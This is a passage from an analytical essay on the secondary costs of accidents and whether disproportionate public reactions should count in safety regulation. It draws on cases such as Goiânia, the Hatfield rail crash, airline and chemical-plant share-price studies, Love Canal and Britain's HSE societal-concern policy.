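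The farms were all outside the city, and nobody ever found contamination in their beef, rice or other grain. The manufactured goods were clean too, and Petterson reports in *The Reality of Perception* (1988) that he found no published suggestion that they might be contaminated. Sales recovered after firms removed the city's name from their labels, which is good evidence that the name itself was putting buyers off.

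More than 8,000 residents obtained official certificates stating that they, their homes or their products were free of contamination. Many Brazilians assumed that the certificates were forged or meaningless, and some took a certificate as a sign that its owner had something to hide. Schools turned away the children of people exposed to the caesium, and some school officials refused to accept inspectors' findings that their buildings were safe. Clean-up workers had more success reassuring residents by accepting food and water in their homes, which showed that the workers trusted their own measurements.

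Public fear also made the clean-up more expensive. The limits that decided who had to leave and which areas to close were about a tenth of the lowest values international bodies recommended. The IAEA blames political and social pressure for these strict limits, and says they directly explain the large volume of radioactive waste, 3,500 cubic metres or more than 275 lorry loads.

Petterson's evidence has some weaknesses. Most of it comes from interviews and press estimates, and he did not compare prices in Goiás, the surrounding state, with prices in other states over the same months. Part of his funding came from Nevada's nuclear waste office, which wanted to know how a small radiation accident might affect tourism there. On the other hand, he had expected the effects to be almost over by March 1988 and reported that he was wrong. The IAEA also reported that sales of the state's main products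 fell by a quarter, a smaller drop than his worst price falls.

The total loss is uncertain. Petterson estimated that the state lost about 1 billion cruzados of taxed sales in October and November. He converted this to $20 million in one publication and $7 million in the other. The first figure implies 50 cruzados to the dollar and the second about 140, the rate he used for costs up to April 1988. Brazil had very high inflation, so $20 million is probably closer to what the sales were worth at the time.

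Valuing the four deaths at the US figure of $8 million each gives $32 million, more than either estimate. The US figure is surely too high for Brazil in 1987, and Petterson thought untaxed trade, which covered most goods, had lost several times as much as taxed trade. The secondary losses at Goiânia were therefore probably larger than the direct harm, but the recorded sales alone do not prove it. Much of what sellers lost also went to other people.

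### Losses and transfers

The farmers got only half the usual price for their crops, but most of the food still reached the shops. Petterson found that wholesalers had exploited farmers' fears that no one would want food from Goiás, bought it at a steep discount, and resold it elsewhere in Brazil at close to normal prices. For each $100 of grain, a farmer might lose $50 and a wholesaler gain nearly as much. The country as a whole had lost very little, since people still ate the grain. When the farmers found out, they agreed among themselves not to sell below the usual price, and prices largely recovered.

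General Motors and a regional medical association were among those that cancelled conventions in Goiânia. Organisers moved many conventions to other cities, where hotels gained most of what hotels in Goiânia lost. Economists call this a transfer, meaning that money or business moves from one person to another without any loss of goods or services. The national loss was only the trouble of rearranging the events and any disadvantage of the new locations.

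A real loss uses up resources or leaves them idle. Examples include grain that rots because nobody will buy it, hotel staff with no guests to serve, and the lorries and labour needed to remove soil that was safe enough to leave. Queuing for screening was also a real loss, since if each of the 125,800 people gave up half a day, the city's residents lost about 63,000 days in total.

Whether a loss is a transfer depends on whose losses the analyst counts. The government of Goiás could fairly treat a convention that moved to São Paulo as a loss, because its residents lost the income. The Brazilian government should also count the gain in São Paulo. Similarly, if foreign buyers switch to another country's beef, Brazil loses money even if the world loses almost nothing.

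Transfers can also lead to real losses. Petterson's informants said that many local producers had profit margins of 5–10%, so even the last 10% of the price fall could leave them with no profit. If a farmer goes bankrupt and the land lies unused for a year, the country loses the harvest. A laid-off hotel worker may take months to find another job, and the rival hotel may fill its extra rooms without hiring anyone. A government may also care that small farmers lost money to wholesalers, even if the wholesalers gained the same amount. But that is a concern about fairness, and recording it as lost output would be misleading.

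### Share prices after air crashes

The largest estimates of what an accident cost often come from falls in share prices. In *Sentiment and stock prices* (2010), Kaplanski and Levy reported that the stock market lost an average of more than $60 billion after an aviation disaster, and they put the actual loss at no more than $1 billion. If these figures are taken at face value, the secondary consequences of an air crash would be at least 60 times its direct cost.

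However, prices reversed within two days, too quickly for the change to reflect how useful aircraft were. Kaplanski and Levy think that a crash makes investors anxious and therefore less willing to hold risky assets. Prices fell more for small, risky companies and for firms in less stable industries. The prices of options, contracts that investors can use to insure against large price changes, implied that investors expected the market to become more volatile, but it did not.

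Someone who sold shares on the day of the crash and bought them back two days later lost money, but whoever held the shares in between gained it, so this is another transfer. Alpha Architect's *Sentiment and Stock Prices* (2011), a summary by an investment firm, suggests buying after disasters to profit from other people's fear. There would be a real loss if, for example, a company abandoned a worthwhile project because it could not raise money that day, but a two-day fall is unlikely to stop many projects.

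The $60 billion is also only 0.4% of a market worth $15 trillion, roughly the value of the US market in the early 2000s. Markets often move by more than that for no obvious reason, so researchers can detect the effect only by averaging over many plane crashes, as Kaplanski and Levy did with large disasters from 1950 to 2007.

Two student studies of individual companies found smaller effects. Havelaar found that one day after the crash, shares in the airline involved had fallen by almost 3.2% relative to their expected return, while its competitors' shares showed no reaction. Businskyte (2025), in *Turbulence Ahead*, found no significant reaction on average to accidents between 2015 and 2025, whether or not they were fatal. These results do not necessarily contradict Kaplanski and Levy, because studies of single companies usually calculate the expected return from the rest of the market's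 return that day, which removes any fall that all companies share. However, the results give little support to the idea that investors expect a typical crash to do lasting damage to air travel.

A lasting fall in one company's shares is better evidence of harm, because a share price is roughly the market's estimate of the company's future profits. But the fall measures the loss to the company's owners, not to society. Suppose an airline's value falls by $300 million after a crash, with $50 million due to the uninsured cost of the aircraft and $250 million due to future profit lost as passengers choose other airlines. If the other airlines gain $200 million in profit from those passengers, the industry has lost $100 million, a third of the first airline's loss.

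### Counting the same loss three times

The 1988 framework lists business sales, property values and economic activity among an accident's possible effects. The list is a sensible guide to where to look for losses, but an analyst who measures each effect and adds them up will usually count some losses more than once.

Suppose a company owns a single hotel near the site of an accident. Its sales are $300,000 a year lower for five years and then recover. It saves $100,000 a year on food, laundry and energy, so its profits fall by $200,000 a year, or $1 million in all (ignoring interest). Investors foresee this, so the company's shares lose $1 million in value. The price a buyer would pay for the building also falls by $1 million, because the building will earn that much less. Some of the guests go instead to a hotel in the next valley, which makes $600,000 more profit than it otherwise would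 have.

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Lost sales | $1.5 million |
| Fall in the value of the shares | $1 million |
| Fall in the value of the building | $1 million |
| Apparent total | $3.5 million |
| Company's actual loss of profit | $1 million |
| Rival hotel's gain | $0.6 million |
| Net loss to the two hotels | $0.4 million |

The apparent total is almost nine times the net loss. Most of the error comes from counting the falls in the value of the shares and the building as separate losses, when both fell only because of the missing profits. The rest comes from ignoring the costs the company saved and the profit its rival made.

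The $0.4 million still omits some losses. Guests who stayed at home lost a holiday that was worth more to them than its price, and guests who went to the next valley may have liked that hotel less. Workers may have lost wages. The safest method is to count each affected person's loss once, then subtract the gains of rivals and their workers. The losses to count are profits for owners, wages for workers who cannot find other work, and inconvenience or lost enjoyment for customers.

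Falls in house prices need to be counted with similar care. A home's price does not depend directly on a hotel's profits, so both losses can be real. But if buyers offer less for a house because they are afraid to live near the site, the lower price already reflects that fear. Adding a separate estimate of what the owners would pay to be rid of it would count it twice. A buyer who does not mind the location also gains part of what the seller lost, because they get the house for less.

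It is easy to make the same mistake with Petterson's figures for Goiânia. Besides the 1 billion cruzados of lost sales, he gives an estimate of about $12 million for local farmers' losses. Some of the lost sales were of farm products, so the two figures overlap, and part of the $12 million that farmers lost went to the wholesalers.

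## Whether secondary costs grow faster than the death toll

Secondary costs, even in the billions, are a reason to give large accidents extra weight only if these costs grow faster than the death toll, which is the third premise.

Ignoring injuries and damage, the total cost of an accident that kills N people is

C(N) = vN + S,

where v is the value of preventing one death and S is the secondary cost. Dividing by N gives a cost per death of v + S/N, which rises with N only if S grows more than in proportion to N.

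### Two invented examples

Both examples are invented and use a v of $10 million. In the first, a regulator closes an industry after any fatal accident, at a fixed cost of $20 billion.

| Deaths | Cost of the deaths | Secondary cost | Total cost per death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | $40 million | $20 billion | $5.01 billion |
| 400 | $4 billion | $20 billion | $60 million |
| 4,000 | $40 billion | $20 billion | $15 million |

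The secondary cost is enormous, but the savings per death prevented fall as the accident gets larger. Preventing the accident with four deaths saves $20.04 billion, while preventing the one with 400 deaths saves only $24 billion.

In the second example the regulator does not always close the industry, but is more likely to do so if more people die.

| Deaths | Chance of closure | Expected secondary cost | Secondary cost per death | Total cost per death |
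| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | $20 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| 10 | 5% | $1 billion | $100 million | $110 million |
| 100 | 80% | $16 billion | $160 million | $170 million |
| 1,000 | 100% | $20 billion | $20 million | $30 million |

Here the secondary cost per death is highest for mid-sized accidents. The expected secondary cost grows 800-fold between one death and 100, much faster than the death toll. At 100 deaths the closure is already likely, so another 900 deaths add only $4 billion. An accident with 1,000 deaths has the same secondary cost per death as an accident with one.

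No weight that raises the death toll to a fixed power can reproduce this pattern. An exponent of about 1.4 would match the total costs at one death and 100 deaths, but the change in costs between 100 and 1,000 deaths would require an exponent of about 0.25.

The table also counts each accident separately, although an industry that has already closed cannot close again. A thousand accidents with one death each would have about a 63% chance of causing the closure at some point. If the closure can happen only once, the expected cost of those accidents is $22.6 billion, not the $30 billion that comes from adding them up separately. The single accident with 1,000 deaths still costs $30 billion.

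Such thresholds are plausible for event-imposed costs too. If a city has 50 free intensive-care beds, the fifty-first badly injured person takes a bed that someone else will need. Unlike the harm from a closure, this harm keeps growing as more casualties arrive.

### Four deaths at Hatfield

On 17 October 2000, an express train from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at 185 km/h when a cracked rail broke under it. Four people died and more than 70 were injured.

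Railtrack, the private company that owned Britain's tracks and signals, feared that other rails had the same fatigue cracks. It imposed 81 emergency speed restrictions two days after the crash, according to Railway Gazette. Rail Magazine's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* puts the eventual total at nearly 2,000 sites. In mid-December, trains from London to Glasgow took eight and three-quarter hours, over three hours longer than usual.

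The National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004) reports that 88% of trains ran on time before the crash and an average of 77% afterwards. Delays reached 7.9 million minutes in the last three months of 2000, compared with 3.4 million in the same months of 2001. The National Audit Office's *Reducing passenger rail delays by better management of incidents* later valued 14 million minutes of delay in 2006–07 at no less than £1 billion in passengers' time, or about £70 a minute. At that rate, the extra 4.5 million minutes in late 2000 cost about £320 million. Four deaths, at the US figure of $8 million each, are valued at about £22 million. Floods caused some of the delays that autumn, but even a quarter of the £320 million would be more than three times the value of the four deaths.

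Railtrack's own accounts show a larger sum. The Irish Times' *Railtrack racks up £534m in losses* reports a charge of £733 million for maintenance and compensation to train operators. Railway Gazette put the extra penalty payments to the operators at £561 million, so most of the charge was a transfer. The operators had lost fares, with passenger revenue down 13% in December, and adding those lost fares to the penalties would count much of the same loss twice.

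Some passengers drove instead. A minister told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 2000) that road travel would have risen by about 1% if everyone who left the railway had gone by car. About 3,400 people a year were dying on British roads, so a 1% increase would mean nearly three more deaths a month, matching the crash's death toll after six weeks. The true number was probably lower, because some people cancelled their journeys or found other transport.

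The death toll cannot explain this reaction. A year earlier, two trains had collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people. *Rail Privatisation*, a timeline by the campaign group Bring Back British Rail, attributes the crash to poor driver training and a signal with a bad safety record. Railtrack had to improve some signals afterwards, but it did not slow trains across the country.

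Hatfield had more signal value than Ladbroke Grove because of what it revealed about Railtrack. The company knew where its signals were, but it had no register of the condition of its track, so it could not tell which other rails were about to break. Hatfield also looked avoidable, since an inspection had found the defective rail 11 months before the crash. In *Remembering Hatfield*, Phillips, who went to the site as a Railtrack manager, considers the crash in many ways worse than Ladbroke Grove because the industry had missed chances to prevent it.

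But Hatfield was also the third major crash in just over three years, and the earlier deaths may have made Railtrack more likely to overreact. The National Audit Office reports that the government and regulators thought the speed restrictions might have lasted too long, partly because managers feared prosecution if there were another accident. If the earlier deaths did have this effect, some of the reaction to Hatfield, where four people died, was a delayed reaction to the 31 deaths at Ladbroke Grove. A formula that scores each accident by its own death toll would not account for this delayed effect.

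### How much of Railtrack's collapse was due to the crash

Railtrack became insolvent and went into administration on 7 October 2001, almost a year after the Hatfield crash. The company already had much larger problems, so the full cost of its collapse cannot be attributed to the crash.

The expected cost of modernising the West Coast main line had risen from £2.1 billion to about £8 billion, an increase eight times the £733 million charge linked to Hatfield. British Rail, the former state operator, had estimated that about 800 km of track needed replacing every year to keep the network in a steady condition, but less than that was replaced in most years. Traffic had grown by 18% since 1997. Railtrack had lost many experienced engineers at privatisation, and under its fixed-price maintenance contracts it could not see what work it was paying for.

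Kemp argues in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* that the privatised railway's business model was unrealistic and could never have paid for the maintenance the railway needed. According to Railway Gazette, investors might have accepted Hatfield as an isolated incident if Railtrack had not also raised its estimate of the income it needed over the next five years by 29%.

The crash exposed some of these older weaknesses. Smith (2004), in *Are Britain's railways costing too much?*, notes that the crash led to a reappraisal of how much maintenance and renewal the network required. But the rails were already cracked, and replacing them made the railway safer. Phillips reports that broken rails have fallen from a 40-year average of 750 a year to about 150. In 2004 the National Audit Office expected spending to remain 30% above its level before Hatfield until at least 2008–09, partly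 because of past under-investment and ageing equipment. Most of that spending is therefore a poor measure of harm from the crash.

The crash can more fairly be blamed for the months of excessive speed restrictions, the journeys people abandoned, and perhaps the timing of Railtrack's failure. Even this smaller set of costs is many times the direct harm. Hatfield, like Three Mile Island, is therefore good evidence that an accident with few deaths can have very large secondary costs.

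### Eschede and the Oder floods

On 3 June 1998, a wheel broke on a high-speed train near Eschede, Germany, and the train derailed and hit a road bridge. The accident killed 101 people, 25 times as many as Hatfield.

Metal fatigue caused both accidents. But Deutsche Bahn, which ran the German train, could identify every other train with the same type of wheel, take it out of service and fit new wheels. Cancellations and checks disrupted services for weeks, but Deutsche Bahn survived and the German network did not have a long national slowdown like Britain's. How easily a company can find and repair the same fault elsewhere may affect secondary costs more than the number of deaths does.

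The year before the Eschede derailment, floods along the Oder and other central European rivers killed 114 people. Raising the death toll to the power of 1.2 gives the floods only 16% more weight than the derailment, and squaring it gives them 27% more. Yet the floods damaged homes, roads, factories and farmland across several countries and cost several billion dollars, far more than the derailment.

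This comparison is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks. Most of the difference is physical damage, a direct consequence that a careful analyst would count separately from the deaths. The floods also had large event-imposed costs, such as output lost while factories were under water, and these depended on how much land the water covered. The two disasters show that a death toll is a poor guide to total losses, but they provide little evidence about whether secondary costs tend to rise with deaths among accidents of the same kind.

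### Explosions at chemical plants

To find out whether secondary costs rise with deaths, researchers need to compare many accidents of one kind. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* examines 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005 (Laguna and Capelle-Blancard, 2010). Half of the explosions killed or seriously injured at least one person, and a quarter released toxic chemicals.

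The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value over the following two days. Each death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with a further loss of about $1 billion.

The $164 million is about 20 times the $8 million that US regulators use to value a death. It includes direct costs, since an explosion that hurts more people probably also destroys more of the plant, and it measures the loss to shareholders rather than to society. Still, it is good evidence that investors expect more serious accidents to cost a company more.

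But if the loss per casualty is constant, the total loss grows only in proportion to the number of casualties. At $164 million each, ten casualties in one explosion cost shareholders $1.64 billion, the same as ten explosions with one casualty each. If a toxic release adds a fixed loss of about $1 billion to this, the cost per casualty falls with size, from $1.16 billion in a release with one casualty to $264 million in a release with ten. An estimate of this form gives one average slope for all the accidents, so it neither rules out faster growth nor provides evidence of it.

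Pollution also has a more lasting effect on share prices than deaths do. *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* (Laguna and Capelle-Blancard, 2010) reports that after six months, companies responsible for toxic releases had lost about 12% more than the others. Explosions that caused pollution led to larger losses than explosions that did not, even when the non-polluting explosions caused casualties.

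They compared these results with the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, when an explosion on an oil rig operated for BP killed eleven workers. Their figures for eleven deaths and a toxic release imply a loss of $2.8 billion, or somewhat more with the injured included. Over one week, BP lost about 6% of its value relative to the market, or roughly $12 billion. The steepest fall came more than a week after the explosion, when attempts to stop the leak had failed and President Obama said that BP would have to pay for the clean-up. Since the death toll had not changed, investors were reacting to the oil spill.

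Share prices could also understate how fast secondary costs grow, because shareholders cannot lose more than the whole value of their shares, however many people an accident kills. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, and Union Carbide's shares lost about 30% in the first month. Exxon's shares lost about 12% after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which killed nobody. Exxon was by far the larger company, so its loss in dollars was probably greater. But a study of shareholders' losses would leave out most of the losses suffered by the people of Bhopal.

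### When one airline's crash hurts its rivals

Air crashes provide better evidence for the premise, because researchers can see whether the damage spreads beyond the company responsible. After a crash, some passengers may switch to other airlines, which would benefit those airlines. Other passengers may decide that flying is dangerous and stay at home, which would hurt every airline. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) found signs of both effects. The more an airline's markets overlapped with those of the airline that crashed, the better its shares did, but crashes also hurt airlines in general.

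Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, asked whether the balance depends on the death toll. They used 113 crashes and US companies. Spruit (2016), in *From Airplane Crash to Stock Price Crash*, a master's thesis that tabulates their estimates, gives these changes in rival airlines' shares relative to their expected returns:

| Deaths in the crash | Change in rivals' shares | Trading days after the crash |
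| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 10 | Up 1.25–1.56% | 10 to 25 |
| 10 to 99 | Down 0.52–1.38% | 2 to 25 |
| 100 or more | Down 0.77–1.01% | 1 to 4 |

Rivals gained from the small crashes and lost from the larger ones. These gains and losses could cancel out in an average over all crashes, which might explain why Havelaar found no reaction among rivals.

After a small crash, much of what the airline loses goes to its rivals, so the industry as a whole may lose very little. After a larger crash, the rivals lose too, so the industry's total loss can grow much faster than the death toll, as the premise requires.

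However, rivals lost about as much after crashes that killed 10 to 99 people as after those that killed 100 or more. If rivals lose the same amount after a crash that kills 50 people as after one that kills 150, their loss per death is three times as high in the smaller crash. This resembles the second invented example, where the cost per death rises up to a point and then falls.

The threshold may not be exactly at ten deaths, because the researchers chose the boundaries between the groups, and a gradual change could produce the same three averages. The periods also differ, so the bottom two rows are only roughly comparable.

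The size of the gain after small crashes is also suspicious. Suppose the crashed airline is worth $5 billion and its rivals are worth $45 billion together. A 1.25% rise would add $560 million to the rivals' value. The crashed airlines' average loss, 2.9% over 25 trading days, would be only $145 million. It is hard to see why a fatal crash would make the whole industry more valuable. Small airlines may have had too much influence on the average, or some of the gain may be chance, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

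An airline's own losses after a crash also rise with the death toll, but probably not in proportion. Spruit cites a 2005 study by Walker and colleagues of 138 crashes, in which airlines lost 3.3% in the first week when fewer than 100 people died and 7.0% when more than 100 did. If the smaller crashes killed an average of 30 people and the larger ones 150, the larger crashes killed five times as many people but caused only about twice the loss. The effect of the death toll was only marginally significant after allowing for other differences between the crashes.

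Other features of a crash mattered at least as much. In the same study, airlines lost 10.7% after crashes caused by terrorism or other crimes and 3.4% after other crashes. They lost 4.6% after crashes on US territory and almost nothing after crashes elsewhere.

### The small accidents nobody studies

Hatfield and Three Mile Island are well known because the reactions to them were so large. Thousands of other accidents with few deaths provoked no such reaction and are little known. A list of famous accidents therefore exaggerates the secondary costs of a typical small accident, and it can hide a real tendency for those costs to rise with the death toll.

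The second invented example shows how. Suppose there are 1,000 accidents that each kill one person, and five that each kill 100. On average, one of the small accidents and four of the large ones close an industry, so a large accident is 800 times as likely to cause a closure. A historian who studies only the five closures will find that each cost $20 billion, whether the accident killed one person or 100, and may conclude that the death toll makes no difference.

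Hatfield shows that a large reaction does not require many deaths, but it does not rule out that more deaths make a large reaction more likely. Ladbroke Grove and Eschede are more useful because they show that accidents with many more deaths do not always cause a larger reaction. But historians choose these cases too, often for the contrast.

The better approach is to list every accident that meets a fixed rule, including those with no further consequences, and then measure what followed. The chemical and airline studies come closest to this, although they cover only publicly traded companies and may miss accidents that received little publicity. Laguna (2009), in *Unexpected Media Coverage and Stock Market Outcomes*, found that news coverage of chemical explosions increased with the harm they did to people and the environment, so any minor explosions missing from the data probably had the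 mildest consequences. The study of 128 hazard events described earlier was broader, but it relied on a panel's judgements of impact instead of measured losses.

This evidence supports thresholds better than steady growth in secondary costs. A higher death toll can turn a loss for one company into a loss for its whole industry, but the cause of the accident, any pollution, and how easily engineers can find the same fault elsewhere can matter more. Where there is a threshold, extra weight is justified only over the range of death tolls in which a major reaction goes from unlikely to likely. Above that range, each further death adds little to secondary costs. For US airlines, the range may begin at around ten deaths, but for railways and chemical plants the evidence does not show whether there is such a range or where it lies.

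## Whether disproportionate reactions should count

The fourth premise is that a public decision-maker should count secondary losses. This does not follow even where those losses rise steeply with the death toll, and it is most doubtful for losses caused by an overreaction.

Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two projects. The first would prevent a train crash that would kill ten people, and the second would prevent 20 separate road deaths. At $8 million per death prevented, the rail project is worth $80 million and the road project $160 million. But the crash would also frighten people into giving up safe rail journeys, at a cost to society of $300 million. If the regulator counts that cost, the rail project is worth $380 million and gets the money, and ten more people die than if the road project had been funded. Ignoring the cost would save those ten people but leave society with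 a foreseeable $300 million loss.

### Reasons to count the loss

A hotel worker who loses a job because tourists are needlessly afraid is as badly off as one who loses a job because of a flood, and may never have shared the tourists' fear. An analyst who can predict such losses but leaves them out underestimates the harm the accident will cause.

Fear is also unpleasant in itself, whether or not it is justified. In *Fear Assessment* (2004), the legal scholar Matthew Adler proposes pricing it like a headache or a cough. An analyst would predict how many days of fear a measure would prevent and multiply that number by a standard price per day, based on interviews about what people would pay to avoid a day of fear.

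Suppose 50,000 people live near a chemical plant, each fears it on 20 days a year, and each day of fear is valued as a $10 loss. Their fear then costs $10 million a year. A new wall that reassured everyone but made nobody safer would be a waste at $30 million a year. Regular air tests and home visits that removed a third of the fear would be worth paying for at $2 million. Adler therefore does not let the public's view of a risk decide how strictly to regulate it. Fear is one harm among many, and regulators usually have to weigh it against deaths and injuries.

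People may also be reacting to something that a death count leaves out. Slovic found that people worry more about risks they dread or can't control. An airline passenger, unlike a driver, can't slow down in fog. Jonathan Wolff argues in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* that the cause of a hazard matters too. He compares a derailment caused by poor track maintenance with one caused by a car that bursts a tyre and skids onto the line. Even if both kill the same number of people, the public will blame the railway much more for the first.

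Wolff uses this point to answer what he calls the irrationality argument. Britain was considering a £3.6 billion system to stop trains passing red signals. It would cost close to £100 million for each passenger's life saved, although Britain's regulators valued preventing a death at little more than £1 million. About six train passengers a year were dying in accidents, compared with 3,500 people on the roads. Wolff replies that such spending is irrational only if saving lives is the sole aim. A society might also want to reduce fear, or to eliminate deaths from malice and negligence first, though he takes no view on whether it should.

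But some of the concern about trains was plainly mistaken. When researchers asked roughly 1,000 people how many passengers died in rail accidents each year, the average answer was 99. Concern about blame also doesn't support extra weight for large accidents in particular. A landlord whose neglected boiler kills one tenant may be more to blame than an airline whose plane hits a flock of birds and crashes, killing 100. Someone who cares about blame should give extra weight to culpable causes, whatever the death toll.

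### Alarm that feeds on itself

Public alarm can also grow without any new evidence of danger. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) start from the finding that people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily think of examples. Talking about a danger makes examples come to mind more easily, which leads to more talk. People who know little about the danger adopt what others seem to believe, while those with doubts keep quiet because doubting a threat to children, for example, looks callous. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade and note that campaigners and companies sometimes start one deliberately.

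Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978, after alarming newspaper stories, a resident named Lois Gibbs organised protests, and the state moved 239 families. Two years later a leaked study reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Scientists later discredited it, but by then President Carter had ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress passed a national clean-up law the same year and had allocated $13.6 billion to it by 1994.

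According to Kuran and Sunstein, follow-up studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents. But with so few families, a study could easily miss a small increase in a rare disease. The $13.6 billion was for waste sites all over the country, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had started drafting such a law before the story broke. So most of that sum is not the cost of a mistake about Love Canal.

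It is unclear whether the panic over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, was disproportionate. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children, and a television programme publicised the claim. Schools stopped serving apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA first estimated the risk at one in 111,000, then reduced it to one in 250,000. The campaigners' figures imply that 20 to 26 million children were exposed, so even the EPA's lowest estimate means 80 to 100 cancers. If all of these were fatal, preventing them would be worth more than $600 million. The panic was a gross overreaction only if a United Nations panel was right that Alar was not dangerous to people at all. Still, as Kuran and Sunstein point out, there were cheaper ways to replace Alar than frightening people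 off apples.

The third case followed a large accident, the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed all 230 people on board. Rumours spread that terrorists were responsible, although none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. Within 45 days, a White House commission proposed new airport security measures, and President Clinton soon signed most of them into law. Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimate that the measures cost more than $6 billion a year, including costs to passengers and airlines. To justify that cost at $8 million per death prevented, they would have to prevent 750 deaths a year, more than the number killed in three such crashes. They might even have caused deaths by leading people to drive instead. Sunstein later expressed some sympathy for the same objections to the airport security introduced after September 2001.

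Counting disproportionate reactions creates two problems. The same facts can lead to panic or indifference depending on the first reports, so the losses are hard to predict. And if regulators pay to avoid public alarm, campaigners and rival firms have more reason to cause it.

Kuran and Sunstein want officials to listen to the public, because alarm can draw attention to a neglected danger and experts have no special authority over what people should value. They think a concern should count if people still hold it once they have accurate information. If people learn that six rail passengers die each year, not 99, and still want to spend more on railways than on roads, the government should take that into account. They also recommend anonymous polls, since people may exaggerate their concern in public to avoid disapproval.

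### Reducing the reaction instead

The engineers Faber, Schubert and Baker have a more practical objection. Society-imposed losses are avoidable, and they think governments can reduce them better through communication and rules prepared in advance than by giving accidents extra weight.

In the example of the train crash, suppose the regulator could spend $10 million on a plan that would cut the loss from public reaction from $300 million to $60 million. The total cost of the crash, including the ten deaths and the plan, would then be $150 million, and the road project, worth $160 million, would be the better choice. But if the plan only halved that loss, the total would be $240 million, and the regulator should still choose the rail project.

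The answer therefore depends on how well such plans work. Wolff considers public information expensive and rarely more than slightly effective, because people distrust almost everyone who might provide it. He suspects that the cheapest way to calm people may sometimes be to spend large sums on nearly useless safety devices. Goiânia partly supports his pessimism, since official certificates persuaded few buyers that the city's goods were clean.

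Rules set in advance may work better, because they do not require changing the public's mind. Sunstein described the move from trains to cars after Hatfield as an overreaction to a small risk. Wolff disagrees, arguing that passengers were responding sensibly to a railway that had almost stopped keeping to a timetable. It was the industry that was too cautious. A rule that set a speed limit for each type of rail crack, and specified when to lift it, could have avoided much of the disruption even if the public had been just as frightened.

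An analyst should therefore count the losses likely to remain after a realistic effort to reduce them, plus the cost of that effort. This avoids underestimating the losses from large accidents by assuming that everyone will react sensibly, or overestimating them by assuming that nobody will try to limit the reaction.

### Societal concern in Britain

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), openly takes public reaction into account. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) separates individual concerns, about harm to oneself and one's family, from societal concerns. Societal concerns are about events that could provoke a political response and have "adverse repercussions" for the institutions responsible for protecting people, including Parliament and the government of the day. HSE feared that a serious accident would make the public lose trust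 in the operator, the regulator and the government, even if the safety arrangements had been very good.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed that the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident there that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant that has exactly this chance of an accident, which would kill 50 of them at random. Each resident's risk of being killed is 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the maximum HSE suggests for members of the public. A slightly more dangerous plant would break the limit for large accidents, even though each resident's risk would still be far below the limit for individuals.

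HSE based this limit on a decision by ministers that the risk from industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable after improvements. It did not derive the limit from the cost of lost trust. The limit therefore reflects what one government was willing to accept, which may already include some worry about public reaction, but nobody can tell how much.

Accidents that kill few people can also cause societal concern. The yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which HSE considered broadly acceptable. HSE still took action against landlords who avoided the cost of simple safety checks, because tenants' deaths caused public concern. This fits Wolff's point about blame better than any rule based on the death toll.

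The concept of societal concern is hard to apply consistently. HSE's *Understanding and responding to societal concerns* called the term "nebulous", and *Taking account of societal concerns about risk*, also from HSE, warned that different groups' concerns often conflict. Wolff thinks the concept combines too many different things to be useful. For example, lost trust can lead people to ignore a flood warning, while a national embarrassment may do no lasting damage. HSE described decisions about hazards that raise societal concerns as intensely political and usually made case by case.

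### Concealment, self-protection and private losses

If publicity counts as a harm, hiding an accident appears to prevent harm. Operators already have a motive to hide accidents, since a boycott costs them money whether or not an analyst counts it. The greater danger is that a regulator who counts public alarm as a harm will also have a reason to keep quiet about accidents.

Some evidence suggests that public attention can distort behaviour. In 1989 the head of the US nuclear industry's own safety body wrote to the NRC, the industry's regulator, to complain about the emphasis on performance measures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. According to the NRC, he thought that pressure from regulators and the public to improve these figures could lead plant staff into unsafe practices, such as hesitating to shut down a faulty reactor. However, his letter warned of what could happen, and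 his members would have benefited from less scrutiny.

Concealment can also backfire. Suppose that reporting a leak would cost a company $100 million in lost sales. Hiding it would cost nothing if it stayed secret and $400 million if it came out. Hiding the leak then pays only if the chance of discovery is below one in four. Regulators can raise that chance by inspecting plants and protecting whistleblowers. An analyst can also avoid rewarding silence by counting only the losses that would follow an honest report. Silence also keeps the operators of other plants with the same fault from learning about it.

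Another worry is that officials will spend public money to protect themselves. Love Canal became a national issue while the state's governor was in a close race for re-election. Kuran and Sunstein saw signs that officials doubted the terrorism theory after Flight 800 but pretended to take it seriously. Wolff describes a milder version, in which each regulator wants as few deaths as possible in its own sector, even if the money would save more lives in another. Viscusi and Gayer argue that government policies are also subject to behavioural and political biases. HSE's definition of societal concern increases this danger because it refers to harm to the institutions themselves.

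One way to limit which reactions count is to ask what the public would lose. An analyst can count the deaths that result when people stop obeying evacuation orders, but leave out a minister's resignation, because the public loses very little if a competent successor takes over.

An industry's losses can also be a poor measure of society's, even after subtracting rival firms' gains. Suppose a factory is worth $50 million a year to its owners, workers and customers, but its smoke does $80 million of damage a year to its neighbours' health. If an accident closes the factory, society gains $30 million a year, before counting the harm from the accident itself. The German reactor closures had the opposite effect, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power. This is a reason to count the effects on everyone, including those who breathe the smoke, while still counting the industry's losses.

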